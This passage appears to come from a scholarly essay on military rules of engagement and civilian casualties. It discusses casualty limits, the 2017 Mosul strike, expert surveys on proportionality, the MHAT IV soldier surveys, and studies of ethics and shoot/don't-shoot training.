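Suppose the ROE let a colonel approve strikes with up to five expected civilian casualties, and a major general up to 15. The colonel can then approve the strike at noon but needs the general's approval at midnight, when the estimate is above five. His authority would be the same whether the workshop made two rockets a month or two hundred, because the casualty estimate doesn't measure what the attack would achieve. He has to weigh the expected casualties against the military benefit himself.

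If the militia also repaired the neighbors' cars there, the workshop would be a dual-use target. The analyst would then have to estimate casualties whatever the earlier levels showed and count everyone inside as a civilian.

A computer could do nearly all of this, since it consists of comparing distances and multiplying. The Joint Chiefs had authorized two software tools for it by 2009, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin included a damage estimator in his design for a weapon that checks its own attacks against the law. But the software, like the analyst, would only produce a casualty estimate and name the officer who must consider it.

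### Who may approve

A target engagement authority is the officer or office that may approve an attack on a given kind of target. US doctrine called the limit on expected civilian deaths the non-combatant casualty cut-off value until 2018, when the military dropped the term, Defense Daily reports. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the publication that setting the number had required commanders to discuss, before a campaign began, how many civilian deaths were acceptable. The Pentagon replied that its estimates are rigorous and that it updates the method with data from weapons and past strikes.

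A regional commander classifies a target as sensitive if the likely civilian harm or political consequences of an attack exceed limits that the ROE normally set. The target then goes through a separate review, which can send the decision up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. This can happen even when the casualty estimate is low, for example because a missed shot might hit a nearby chemical plant.

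For the fifth question in the 2009 instruction, an officer has to ask both whether the harm would be excessive and whether he must pass the decision to a higher commander. In *King of Battle, Your counsel is calling*, an article for artillery officers, the Army lawyer DePaul shortens this to whether the harm would exceed the commander's guidance and so require a higher commander's decision. DePaul explains the legal test of excessive harm elsewhere in the article, but a lieutenant who remembered only the shorter question could conclude that a strike below the limit needs no further thought.

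DePaul also describes how President Trump called off a strike on Iranian radars and air defenses in June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone. He had learned that the strike would kill 150 people, which he said was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". News reports did not make clear whether the 150 were civilians, so it is uncertain which of the two legal meanings of "proportionate" applied. In either case, he had an estimate of the deaths but still had to decide whether it was too many.

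### Two snipers in al-Jadida

In March 2017, Iraqi forces were retaking Mosul from the Islamic State (ISIS) with air support from a US-led coalition. On the morning of 17 March, two ISIS snipers on the second floor of a house in the al-Jadida district were firing at soldiers of Iraq's Counter Terrorism Service. *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* (Isler 2017) gives the American account of what followed.

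An Iraqi observer asked for an air strike, and his battalion and brigade commanders agreed. The request went to a coalition strike cell in Erbil, where staff checked intelligence on the area and past reports of civilians there. The target engagement authority approved one GBU-38, a 500-pound guided bomb with about 192 pounds of explosive, and chose a delayed fuse, which he expected to confine the damage to the second floor. The whole house collapsed, although engineers later calculated that the bomb alone should have damaged no more than 16 to 20 percent of it. More than 100 people had taken shelter on the lower floors, and 101 of them died, along with four people next door. Another 36 people may have been inside the house.

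In December 2016 the coalition let some advisers near the front call in strikes without going through a strike cell. But this request went through one, so the change does not obviously explain what went wrong. Isler's summary omits the approving officer's rank and the limit on civilian deaths he was working under.

An American military file that Airwars (2022) published lists competing claims about the number of dead and the cause. The Iraqi military counted 61 dead and blamed ISIS, civil defense workers at the scene reported at least 137 bodies, and other reports ranged from 230 to 520. Residents blamed air strikes. Isler, an Air Force general, concluded that the American bomb had set off a large store of ISIS explosives at the back of the second floor. The crater was at the back of the house, away from where the bomb had entered, and the damage would have required more than four times the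 explosive in the bomb. Investigators also found traces of PETN and nitroglycerin, which they said did not match the bomb. Garamone reported that, according to Isler, an Iraqi inquiry reached the same conclusion.

The traces are weak evidence by themselves, because ISIS had been setting off bombs in the area for days. The crater's position is stronger evidence. But Isler was investigating a strike by his own side, and outsiders got only a summary of his evidence, without the measurements.

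The dispute about the explosives matters a great deal for who is to blame for the deaths, but less for the approval, because the officer in Erbil did not know anyone was sheltering in the house. Estimates leave out civilians nobody knows about, so no limit on expected deaths, however low, would have sent this strike to a more senior officer for approval.

It is harder to say whether he should have suspected that civilians were inside. Isler writes that Iraqi soldiers had watched the house for three days and seen no civilians enter it. But coalition surveillance had shown ISIS fighters forcing families out of their homes in the same district, and those families needed somewhere to go. A neighbor had invited them in. Isler also writes that ISIS fighters had knocked holes in the walls between houses and could move around unobserved, so the soldiers could infer little from an empty street about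 who was indoors. An officer who had put these facts together might have asked for a smaller weapon or another way to deal with the snipers. He had little time, since this was the sixth of 81 coalition attacks in support of the Iraqi unit that day, an average of one every 18 minutes.

Almost nobody who knew that a strike would kill more than 100 civilians would defend it as a way to stop two snipers. Israel's Supreme Court considered a similar case in its 2006 ruling on targeted killings. It thought that soldiers may shoot a sniper on his porch even if a neighbor is harmed, but may not bomb the building from the air and harm scores of residents. In a passage quoted in the legal journal JUSTICE, the court also called the balance difficult and wanted judges to proceed case by case. Its two examples are easy because they differ so much in how many civilians are harmed, but officers have to decide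 the cases in between.

### Twenty civilians in Gaza

In May 2023 Israel killed three senior commanders of Palestinian Islamic Jihad in strikes that opened a short operation in Gaza. The strikes also killed ten other people, and *Proportionality in Warfare* (Shapira and Shafran Gittleman, 2023) discusses the operation as a problem of proportionality. The limits became much looser after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. According to a New York Times investigation published in December 2024, an order issued within hours of the attack let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians each, even when the target was a low-ranking fighter. The Israeli military acknowledged changing its rules after the attack but said its forces had followed the law.

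The reply does not contradict the report, because the law sets no numerical limit. But an order that applies the same limit to strikes on a senior commander and on a single rifleman can be lawful only if the officers who use it still refuse many strikes with casualty estimates below 20.

Applying the limit also depends on an estimate. Just Security describes how Israeli intelligence officers made many such estimates. They compared phone and Wi-Fi use in a neighborhood with prewar levels to estimate how many residents remained. If half had left, they assumed that a building that normally housed ten people now held five. They typically did not watch the building itself before the strike.

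An average of this kind may be roughly right for a neighborhood but badly wrong for a house. Families who flee often move in with relatives, so some houses will be empty while others hold three families. A strike does the most harm when it hits one of the crowded houses, and the average understates how many people are inside. In al-Jadida, the evicted families had gathered in one house.

### Asking experts for the number

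If trained people agreed on how many deaths were excessive, an army could write their answer down. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested whether trained people do agree by surveying 289 academics who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 ordinary Americans.

Each participant read about a country that is defending itself against an unjust invasion and has a chance to bomb an enemy target. The target is the enemy's main headquarters in one scenario and a fairly small air base in the other. Both are close to a crowded residential area, and a less harmful attack would not work. Participants could answer that the attack was permissible only if no civilians died, almost regardless of how many died, or up to a number of deaths that they had to name. They could also say that they had no reasoned answer. Some participants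 also read that the army expected about 30 deaths.

*The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), a longer report on the same experiment, gives the highest number of deaths participants would accept. Each cell shows the median answer, followed by the range of the middle half of answers.

| Group | Headquarters | Air base |
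|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50 to 500) | 50 (15 to 100) |
| Officers | 50 (30 to 200) | 50 (20 to 100) |
| Ordinary Americans | 47.5 (10 to 100) | 40 (12 to 100) |

The officers and academics seemed to understand the principle. They chose the extreme answers less often than the ordinary Americans did, and on average they accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. But they did not agree on a number. The Americans in both groups gave higher and more scattered answers than the others, while the officers' combat experience and the academics' field of study made no real difference. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* emphasized that the Israeli officers were less tolerant of civilian deaths than the American ones. The survey took place years before the orders of October 2023, so officers' answers to a questionnaire may be a poor guide to the limits their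 army sets after an attack.

The results are less discouraging than they look. Only 99 of the 234 officers and 66 of the 289 academics named the highest number of deaths they would accept in a strike on the headquarters, so the ranges describe a minority of each group. Of those who named a number, about three-quarters of the officers and at least three-quarters of the academics would have accepted 30 deaths. They disagreed much more about 100. An officer considering a real strike only has to decide whether the estimated number of deaths is acceptable, which is easier for some numbers than others, and does not have to name the highest number he would ever accept.

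In a comment on the 2019 report, the legal scholar Mordechai Kremnitzer gives another reason for the spread. The scenarios leave the military value of each target vague, so participants who agreed about morality may have imagined different gains. He suggests stating the expected advantage in lives saved where possible. He would also ask officers how many deaths among their own civilians they would accept in a comparable enemy attack.

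His colleague Amichai Cohen argues that the law was never meant to supply a number. He thinks the proportionality rule protects civilians mainly by requiring care, which means gathering intelligence, planning to reduce harm, giving warnings, leaving the decision to whoever knows most about the likely effects, and investigating afterward. He notes that in the few cases where international courts have convicted people of disproportionate attacks, the defendants had also failed to take precautions. Inspectors can check whether an army met these duties far more easily than whether 40 deaths were too many. But an army could meet them all and still kill 40 people for a target that justified only two deaths.

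The experiment is a problem for McDowell, who thinks good moral judgment is like perception. If he is right, people with long practice in a subject should mostly see the same thing when they look at the same case. He could reply that a few paragraphs on a screen are not enough to see a case properly, or that publishing articles about war does not make anyone wise about it. *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), by three of the researchers, turns to virtue ethics, the tradition McDowell draws on. Virtue ethics may help armies choose and train the people who decide, but two wise commanders could still give different answers.

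The results don't help someone who wants to build a machine that makes these judgments either. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said the missing piece was a coefficient for converting military value into a permitted number of deaths, and that nobody knew what it should be. An engineer could instead train software on officers' answers, but using the Americans' answers would produce a more permissive weapon than using the Israelis'.

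### What a limit decides

Officers can treat a limit on expected deaths as a rule about who decides. In the invented strike, the major general may refuse six casualties for a workshop that makes two rockets a month, and accept 14 for one that is about to supply an offensive. The colonel has the same freedom below five. Neither has to think that five casualties are acceptable and six are not, because the limit only sends the worst cases to someone with more staff and a wider view of the war. Applying it is easy and doesn't require a complete moral code.

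This works only if a fair number of strikes go above the limit, or if the officers below it keep judging each strike. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that officers approve 1,000 strikes under a limit of five, each with four expected civilian deaths. The expected total is 4,000 deaths, and no general will have considered any of these strikes, although he may spend an hour on a single strike with six expected deaths. The law doesn't require anyone to consider the total either, because the proportionality rule applies to each attack separately, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium* explains. A tired officer with many requests waiting may also come to treat the limit as an allowance, in which case whoever set it has made most of the moral decisions in the campaign without knowing what the targets would be.

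Dropping the cut-off value from American doctrine removed the allowance for civilian deaths. It also removed the occasion Holewinski valued, when commanders had to say how many deaths they would accept. Setting the limit at zero avoids both problems but somewhat hinders the mission. Petraeus did roughly this in Afghanistan when he required commanders to determine that no civilians were present.

An army could count refusals to learn whether its officers are weighing each target or relying on the casualty limit instead and approving nearly every strike below it. For example, if officers who may approve strikes with up to 20 expected deaths have refused some at 15 and approved others at 15, they are still weighing each target.

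## Surveys of whether soldiers know and follow the rules

Trials and inquiries give some of the best evidence of what soldiers know about their rules. Mowris's platoon leader admitted that he found his rules vague, and Taylor's lieutenant agreed that he would shoot if he were 51 percent sure of a target. But courts hear from soldiers only after something has gone wrong, while surveys also reach soldiers whose conduct nobody has investigated. The best-known survey is one the US Army ran in Iraq as part of a mental health study.

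### The 2006 survey in Iraq

The Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), usually called MHAT IV, is the report of the fourth team the office sent to study the mental health of troops in Iraq. The general commanding coalition forces there asked the team to include questions about the treatment of civilians, which no earlier team had asked about. The team worked between 28 August and 3 October 2006, according to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008). It anonymously surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines.

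About 10 percent of the soldiers and marines surveyed said they had mistreated civilians, which meant stealing from a civilian or unnecessarily damaging property or hitting or kicking someone (Wood, 2007, *Defense Department Releases Findings of Mental Health Assessment*). Only 47 percent of the soldiers and 38 percent of the marines agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants with dignity and respect. Fewer than half would report a comrade for unethical behavior. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, 41 percent of soldiers and 44 percent of marines would allow torture to save a comrade's life.

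Major General Gale Pollock, the acting Surgeon General, told reporters that these were the thoughts of people who had seen friends killed, and that good leadership kept troops from acting on them. "They're not torturing the people," she said. That may be true, but one in ten had admitted to some other kind of mistreatment. In *U.S. Marines unlikely to report civilian abuse* (2007), a news story on the same briefing, she says that soldiers with high levels of anger, heavy combat experience or symptoms of mental illness were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians.

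The 10 percent figure may be too low. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives the soldiers' answers in more detail, and 13 percent of them reported damaging property unnecessarily. That is more than the 10 percent who had supposedly done any of the three things, and the gap has no obvious explanation.

Unit leaders and medical staff mostly chose who took part in the survey, and they drew mainly on combat brigades, so the results do not describe all American troops in Iraq. Soldiers also had to decide for themselves whether a kick had been "necessary", so a soldier who thought all his kicks were necessary would have reported none.

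Headlines about reporting comrades also need careful reading. Soldiers rated each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which let them answer that they were undecided. Thirty-six percent agreed that they would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian, and the other 64 percent included undecided soldiers.

The questions closest to ROE were about other members of the soldiers' units. Eleven percent of the soldiers said that members of their unit "modify" the rules to accomplish the mission, and 6 percent said that members "ignore" them. These answers don't give a rate of violations, because several soldiers may have been describing the same person.

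### Ninety minutes of ethics training

The 2006 survey led to a recommendation for ethics training. When another team repeated the survey in 2007, the Army still had no systematic program, and soldiers' answers had hardly changed. The general commanding one division in Iraq then ordered his staff to develop a training program. Warner and colleagues tested it on an infantry brigade of about 3,500 soldiers in the middle of a 15-month deployment.

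Each leader trained the leaders directly below him, and so on until everyone had been trained. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, the leader followed a script and showed clips from war films to start a discussion. A clip from *Platoon* shows soldiers attacking villagers in a rage, and one from *Black Hawk Down* shows a soldier trying to work out whether a child is an enemy fighter. According to the script, killing civilians is clearly wrong in most cases, but it can be hard to tell who is a civilian. The training left that question for discussion.

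To measure the effect of the training, Warner and colleagues compared two sets of answers from the same brigade. The first came from 397 soldiers who took part in the 2007 survey, three or four months into the deployment. The second came from 421 soldiers, out of 500 chosen at random, who agreed to answer the same questions three or four months after the training. The table gives the percentage of soldiers in each survey who reported each behavior or agreed with each statement.

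| | Iraq, 2006 (1,320) | Iraq, 2007 (2,195) | Brigade before training (397) | Brigade after training (421) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed at a noncombatant | 37 | 34 | 30 | 21 |
| Damaged property unnecessarily | 13 | 14 | 14 | 5 |
| Hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Unit members "modify" the ROE | 11 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Unit members "ignore" the ROE | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
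| Would report a comrade for killing or injuring an innocent noncombatant | 44 | 41 | 42 | 64 |
| Would report a comrade for violating the ROE | 36 | 35 | 37 | 62 |

The share of the brigade's soldiers who had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond fell from 30 to 11 percent. The share who agreed that torture should be allowed to save a comrade fell from 39 to 27 percent.

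These are large changes for an hour and a half of discussion, but the study had no randomized control group. Every brigade in the division received the training, so none could serve as an untrained comparison. The surveys were anonymous, so Warner and colleagues could not match each soldier's answers from before and after the training. Other changes in the brigade during those months could have produced some of the improvement.

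Warner and colleagues answer one version of this objection well, that soldiers behave better as they gain experience. In the 2007 survey, soldiers who had been in Iraq longer reported more misconduct and were less willing to report a comrade. The trained group had also seen more combat than the earlier group. For example, 37 percent had seen dead Americans, compared with 29 percent of the earlier group. Both facts suggest that conduct would have worsened without the training.

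They have a weaker reply to the worry that soldiers had learned which answers their commanders wanted. Anonymity protects soldiers from punishment, but they may still want to give respectable answers, and they can say they would report a friend without having to do it. The drop in admitted property damage is more persuasive because it concerns things they had done. But the training could have changed what they were willing to admit, or what damage they considered necessary.

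The answers about ROE hardly changed. The drops in "modify" and "ignore" were small enough to be chance, and so was the drop in hitting and kicking. The rates were low to begin with, so these results don't show that the training failed on those points. By a standard calculation, a survey would need nearly 2,000 soldiers in each group to be likely to detect a real fall in "modify" of the size in the table.

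In the second survey, Warner and colleagues found that soldiers with signs of post-traumatic stress disorder had mistreated civilians more often, but the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for combat experience and other differences. How much combat a soldier had seen remained the strongest predictor of misconduct. All 28 soldiers who admitted damaging property or hitting someone unnecessarily had been in combat, though so had 87 percent of the whole sample.

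### Law, comrades and habit

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works with armies and armed groups to promote the law of armed conflict, has twice studied why fighters keep to limits or break them. *The Roots of Behaviour in War* (2004) partly examined whether the ICRC's own efforts to prevent violations took enough account of the people who carry the weapons. For *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018), six scholars spent two years on eight case studies in five countries. They looked at formal norms, such as laws and orders, and at the informal norms of the group a fighter belongs to.

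The scholars studied two state militaries and several kinds of armed group. The ICRC describes socialization, the process by which rules become socially accepted and then followed in battle, as the key to restraint. A soldier restrained in this way may hold his fire because people in his unit don't shoot in such situations, regardless of how much of the law he remembers.

The research included a survey of more than 400 Australian soldiers. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, one question tested what would lead soldiers to show restraint in a given scenario. Officers were more likely than enlisted soldiers to be swayed by a legal assessment and by the opinions of others in their unit, and the two together influenced officers most. If this holds in the field, legal advice has less effect on enlisted soldiers, who are more likely than officers to be holding a rifle.

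But a soldier answering a questionnaire is not under fire, and his comrades' opinions can also push him toward shooting. In Wardak, an unidentified speaker on the radio helped persuade Taylor's platoon to fire on a car.

The case studies have a different weakness. Political Violence at Glance's *What Are the Roots of Restraint?* points out that they are not a fully controlled analysis, since other features of a group or a conflict might explain why some fighters held back. Its example is Ansar Dine, an Islamist armed group that avoided corporal punishment in the Malian town of Kidal. The suggested explanation is the group's ties to the community and the moderating influence of local sharia judges. If so, the restraint did not come from training in the law of armed conflict.

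*Combatant socialization and norms of restraint* examines American officer training through surveys and interviews with cadets at the US Military Academy, cadets in the Army's university training program, and active-duty soldiers. The results suggest that military socialization can change soldiers' preferences about how to fight. The soldiers tended to see protecting civilians as giving up some military advantage and some of their own side's safety, a problem the study calls the "combatant's trilemma".

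ROE settle part of the trade-off between protecting troops and protecting civilians. McChrystal, for example, told his troops to accept more risk around Afghan houses. But the rules leave the rest to judgment, so two soldiers who know them equally well may still act differently when they are unsure who is in a house. Training that changes soldiers' preferences affects how they use that freedom, though a cadet's preferences are weak evidence of what he will do as a lieutenant.

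### Not knowing, not obeying, and not needing to ask

A soldier who kicks a prisoner may not know the rules forbid it, or may know and be too angry to care. Another soldier may treat prisoners well for years without thinking of a rule. Surveys can easily group these soldiers together, though each case bears differently on whether combat ethics can be codified.

Soldiers' ignorance of the rules is mostly a problem for trainers and drafters. At most, it supports the weak form of the anti-codifiability thesis, that an adequate code would be too complicated for people to use.

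A soldier who says that he did not know how to respond, though, may mean that he had forgotten his orders or that they gave no answer. The fall from 30 to 11 percent suggests that much of the uncertainty came from forgotten orders, since leaders could remove it by explaining what they expected. Some of the remaining 11 percent may have faced a case like the one with the child, which would matter a good deal to McDowell, but the published figures do not describe these cases.

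These figures also don't show how well soldiers knew their ROE. Warner and colleagues asked soldiers after the training whether it had been clear, and 97 percent said it had made clear how to behave toward noncombatants. A soldier can be sure of a rule and have it wrong, like Kallop, who thought that declaring a house hostile removed the need to distinguish among the people inside. To test this knowledge properly, researchers would have to ask soldiers specific questions, such as whether they may fire a warning shot at a man who runs away, and compare the answers with their orders. An army might be reluctant to publish the results, because the questions and correct answers would reveal secret rules.

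Knowing a rule and breaking it is a failure of discipline. The Army's manual forbade any physical contact during questioning, so a soldier who favored torture to save a comrade may have known the rule and disagreed with it. *Engaged Leadership and Battlefield Ethics* lists low levels of training and poor unit discipline as key indicators of misconduct, but they need different remedies. Teaching the law will do little to restrain a soldier who already knows it and is angry at the death of a friend. A machine would not feel that anger, which is why Ronald Arkin cites the MHAT figures in arguing that robots might behave better than soldiers.

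Disobedience counts against a code only if the person who disobeyed was right to do so. "Modify" in the survey could cover a squad that invented a threat to justify searching a house roughly, or a gunner who fired across a line to stop a massacre. The soldiers did not have to say which they meant, so the 11 percent figure is no evidence for McDowell's thesis.

A soldier who refuses to report a comrade may still try to stop him. Before the training, 34 soldiers in the brigade said they had seen a member of their unit mistreat a civilian, and 20 said they had stopped someone from doing so. The two groups may not fully overlap, but some soldiers evidently dealt with misconduct themselves. An army that relies only on reports would never learn of these cases, and the worst offenders could go on to mistreat civilians elsewhere.

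Armies hope for the third possibility, that soldiers act rightly without consulting a rule. Martins expected soldiers under stress to act on habit, and the ICRC's idea of socialization is similar. McDowell's kind person also acts well without consulting rules. But people can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar, and linguists can still write many of those rules down. So even if a soldier acts without consulting a rule, a rule might still describe what he does.

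Better evidence would come from cases where the rules give no answer or the wrong one and experienced soldiers still act well. *The Importance of Combat Ethics Training* (Clark, 2009), by a Marine major with two tours in Iraq, describes an invented case that could serve as a test. A squad approaches a mountain village two weeks after a mine killed its sergeant. Families are watching from the rooftops when men with rocket launchers appear among them and open fire. The new squad leader, Corporal Young, is angry but shouts to his marines to check their targets, so he knows the rule and applies it. Then he learns that an enemy machine gun is inside one of the buildings. He has a vehicle with a heavy machine gun behind him, a wounded marine, and no way to be sure who else is in the building. The ban on attacking civilians does not settle whether he should use the heavy gun, fall back, or send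 men forward. If experienced squad leaders mostly agreed on an answer, and nobody could write a rule that also gave their answers in other villages, McDowell's view would have much stronger support than any of these surveys provides.

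## Shoot or don't-shoot training: learning lethal judgment from examples

Armies also train soldiers on invented cases that give them only seconds to decide, whereas a reader can consider the case of Corporal Young's machine gun at length. In shoot/don't-shoot training, a trainee with a weapon watches a scene on a screen or in a virtual-reality headset until, for example, a man reaches into his coat. The trainee fires or holds fire, and an instructor then reviews the decision with him.

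McClung's *Law of Land Warfare and Rules of Engagement* (2004) describes the Engagement Skills Trainer 2000, a US Army simulator that imitated 11 weapons and used compressed air to produce recoil. Its scenarios for military police included hostages and bystanders, but its infantry scenarios did not. McClung, an Army colonel, thought this omission would be the easiest fault to fix in the Army's simulators because it needed only new scenarios.

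Units also rehearse in the field. In an exercise before a brigade of the 1st Armored Division went to Kosovo in 2000, its soldiers fired on a mock civilian who had accidentally crossed the border. They also let a vehicle carrying a mock bomb into their living area. They discussed both mistakes in an after-action review and practiced the tasks again.

### The boy with the box

Martins wanted the Army to publish a book of vignettes to go with his RAMP rules, and he drafted nine. He based them on real incidents so that skeptical soldiers could not dismiss them as unrealistic.

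In one scenario, American troops are protecting relief supplies in a famine-stricken country, where armed bands have fired on them in recent days. A soldier is riding in the back of the second of two Humvees, with a round in the chamber of his rifle and the safety on. His commander has heard that adults are giving grenades to children, so he has added to the rule on anticipating attack. Soldiers are now to treat local people as hostile if they carry something the size of a grenade and ignore warnings to stay away.

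A crowd in a market street surrounds the vehicles but keeps several feet back. A truck ahead stops, so the convoy stops too. A boy with what looks like a small box in one hand runs up behind the Humvee. The soldier shouts at him to stay away, but the boy puts his hand inside the rear of the vehicle.

Martins wanted instructors to teach that the soldier should fire an aimed shot at the boy. The boy has ignored the warnings, and the box is big enough to be a grenade. He is too far away for the soldier to grab but close enough for a grenade to kill everyone in the vehicle, and he could drop one in a split second. Milder steps have failed or would take too long.

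A Marine sergeant in Somalia shot a boy in these circumstances on 4 February 1993. The marines rushed him to the nearest hospital, where he died. All the witnesses supported the sergeant's account, and the investigation found that he had acted appropriately. But nobody recovered the box, so the boy may have been only trying to steal something. The answer in the vignette is right even if he was.

### What a correction teaches

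In another of Martins's vignettes, set in a similar city, a boy reaches through the window of a moving Humvee, pushes a soldier's head back and takes his prescription sunglasses. The right answer is to hold fire, watch for other thieves, and ask back at base how to claim for the glasses. In the incident behind this vignette, a marine fired a canister round over his shoulder and wounded two boys, one of whom was standing nearby drinking grapefruit juice. A military panel found that the marine had used excessive force.

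Both boys reach into an American vehicle. A trainee who had seen only the boy with the box might conclude that reaching in makes a boy dangerous. He would learn otherwise from the case of the boy who steals sunglasses, because the thief is unarmed and already getting away, and the commander has not warned of grenades. Martins gives soldiers a list of things to consider, such as how many people they face, how close they are and what they are carrying. But he doesn't weight them, so a soldier learns how much each one matters by getting cases wrong and hearing why.

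*Rules of Engagement Dilemma Training*, a 1995 list of more than 30 practice situations, also varies one feature at a time. For example, a large approaching crowd may appear jubilant, appear angry, or have unknown intentions, and looters may attack a building that the troops are protecting or one that they aren't.

Martins saw a danger in writing such distinctions into the rules. Soldiers may treat a list of hostile signs as a checklist that automatically permits them to fire. If the rule sets out escalating steps, they may feel obliged to go through every one while someone is attacking them. His scoring sheet for instructors has twelve pass-or-fail items, one of which requires the soldier to skip the milder steps when a threat quickly becomes deadly. A soldier who fails any item fails the task, and the instructor then shows him what he did wrong and how to do it correctly.

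Trainees also learn whatever an exercise happens to reward. McClung describes two computer war games in which a force that came under fire in a busy street could shoot back without hitting bystanders. He worried that soldiers would learn to answer an ambush with massed fire without thinking about the people around them.

### Experiments on shooting the wrong person

In *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment*, Biggs, Cain and Mitroff (2015) found that players who shot more civilians in a simulated shooting game tended to have trouble with attention and with response inhibition, the ability to stop an action one is about to take. Civilian deaths in the game had no relation to motor impulsivity, commonly called an itchy trigger finger.

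Some of the volunteers then spent three one-hour sessions on two inhibition tasks, while the others practiced visual search (Association for Psychological Science, *Itchy Trigger Finger?*). When everyone played the game again, those who had practiced stopping shot fewer civilians, but the others did not improve. The Army Research Office paid for the study. According to Duke Today (2015), the researchers did not yet know which part of the training had helped or how long the benefit would last.

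Hamilton, Lambert and colleagues, including Biggs, pointed out in their 2019 live-fire study, *Can cognitive training improve shoot/don't-shoot performance?*, that this research was weak because it had relied on untrained people, simulated weapons, or both. *When failure is not an option*, a proposal for police firearms training, adds that general "brain training" has little use in real life and that exercises should resemble the situations officers will face.

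Experiments with police cadets have followed that advice. In *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, one group of cadets learned where to look and what to attend to, while another took a traditional firearms course. Both groups responded to video scenes with live ammunition on an indoor range. The cadets who had trained their attention made better decisions, while the traditional group got better at hitting a geometric target quickly. *Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios* replicated a similar experiment with second-year cadets. Both groups scored close to the maximum, and the attention training mainly improved how the cadets carried out their responses. A test in which nearly everyone makes the right decision cannot show much about whether training improves judgment.

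Officers found a more realistic scenario much harder. In *A Reasonable Officer*, 34 of 122 participants shot someone they should not have. Fourteen shot a man with a knife who was threatening to harm only himself, and 25 shot a bystander who suddenly pointed a phone at them to film; five shot both. Officers with stronger stress reactions were more likely to shoot the man with the knife, as were those with more training, whose odds rose 37 percent with each additional level.

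That result does not show that training made the officers worse, because nobody assigned them to different amounts of training and those with more may have differed in other ways. But the better-trained officers may also have practiced shooting at people with knives so often that they did it here, which would fit Martins's view that people under stress fall back on what they have practiced.

### From the simulator to real encounters

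These experiments tested trainees on a screen, at a firing range or in a staged scene. None followed them into real encounters, so the experiments cannot show that training saves civilians in war. The cadets in *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* behaved more cautiously with live ammunition than they usually did with training weapons, so results from a video game may exaggerate how readily people shoot. But the trainees faced no return fire, which may have made them less ready to shoot than they would be in combat.

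*Law of War at the Lowest Tactical Level* (Collier, 2019) describes a Marine company that fought at Nasiriyah during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, against fighters in civilian clothes who were mixed with noncombatants. The company's commander, Mike Brooks, later credited military lawyers with turning the ROE into scenario-driven drills. Brooks was there and knew his men, but the article has no figures on civilian deaths that would show whether the drills worked.

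A proper test would be difficult. Suppose one soldier in 1,000 wrongly shoots someone during a deployment, and good training halves that rate. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 47,000 soldiers in each group to be likely to detect the difference, and they would have to learn of every wrongful shooting.

Instructors could also use simulators to identify people who aren't ready for duty. According to *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, trainees who keep track of what is happening around them appear less likely to fire on an unarmed person. The researchers suggest testing for this before certifying anyone for duty, though they want more evidence first. An army that did this would be assuming that the people who fail in the simulator are the ones who would fail in the field.

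### What the reviewer has to know

Most of the experiments are easy to score. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* (2026), a review of 15 eye-tracking studies, describes the usual four outcomes: the participant either shoots or holds fire, and the suspect is either armed or unarmed. The scorer only needs to know whether the suspect was armed, and whoever made the video decided that.

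Sergeant Taylor would have failed under this system because Aqilah Hikmat was unarmed. The officer who conducted his hearing thought Taylor had acted reasonably given what he knew. Martins also grades the case of the boy with the box by what the soldier could reasonably believe. This is fairer to the soldier, but the reviewer must then know how sure a soldier has to be before shooting a child, and he can't learn that from any video.

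He must also know the commander's instructions. In a vignette based on an American show of force in Panama in 1989, a soldier runs from a helicopter and sees a local machine gunner aiming at him. The right answer is to dive to the ground and crawl to the trees, because the commander has explained that the local forces will probably point their weapons out of fear and that aiming alone does not show hostile intent. In the real operation, the Panamanians did aim at the marines who landed, the marines held their fire, and nobody was hurt. A reviewer who had not heard from the two commanders might well mark this answer wrong, along with the correct answer in the other vignette, which is to shoot a boy with a box.

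Reviewers may also disagree about the rules themselves. A 2005 U.S. Naval Institute article criticized ROE cards from Iraq with the sequence "Shout, Shove, Show your weapon, Shoot". An instructor who followed those cards would mark down a trainee who fired at a gunman without shouting first. The article preferred guidance that one commander had adapted from *Graham v. Connor*, a US Supreme Court case about police use of force. Under that guidance, a threat of death or serious injury was enough to authorize deadly force, so an instructor who followed it could pass the same trainee.

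Some exercises leave the answer open. In the Government of Canada's *Scenario*, the trainee and a partner are documenting a possible atrocity when a policeman walks toward them, waving his weapon but not aiming it. One option is to wait until the threat is clear before firing, accepting that the policeman might kill the partner first. The Canadian notes classify this as an ROE problem, not an ethical dilemma. That is hard to accept, because the trainee must decide how much danger his partner should bear to avoid killing a policeman who may be harmless. The Company Leader's *On Watch (Sniper Emplacement)* (2020), about sniper teams on the Afghan border, has "no ONE right answer" but "varying degrees of right and wrong". A reviewer can rank such answers only if he already has some idea of what makes one better.

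Even an answer that everyone accepts may not work in practice. Martins's version of the Beirut bombing ends with the sentry loading his rifle and firing at the driver. The sentry on Post 7 tried to do that, but the truck was inside the building before he could fire. A reviewer grading his response on paper would have passed him, but a timed simulation would have shown that his rifle should already have been loaded.

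### Learning from examples, in soldiers and machines

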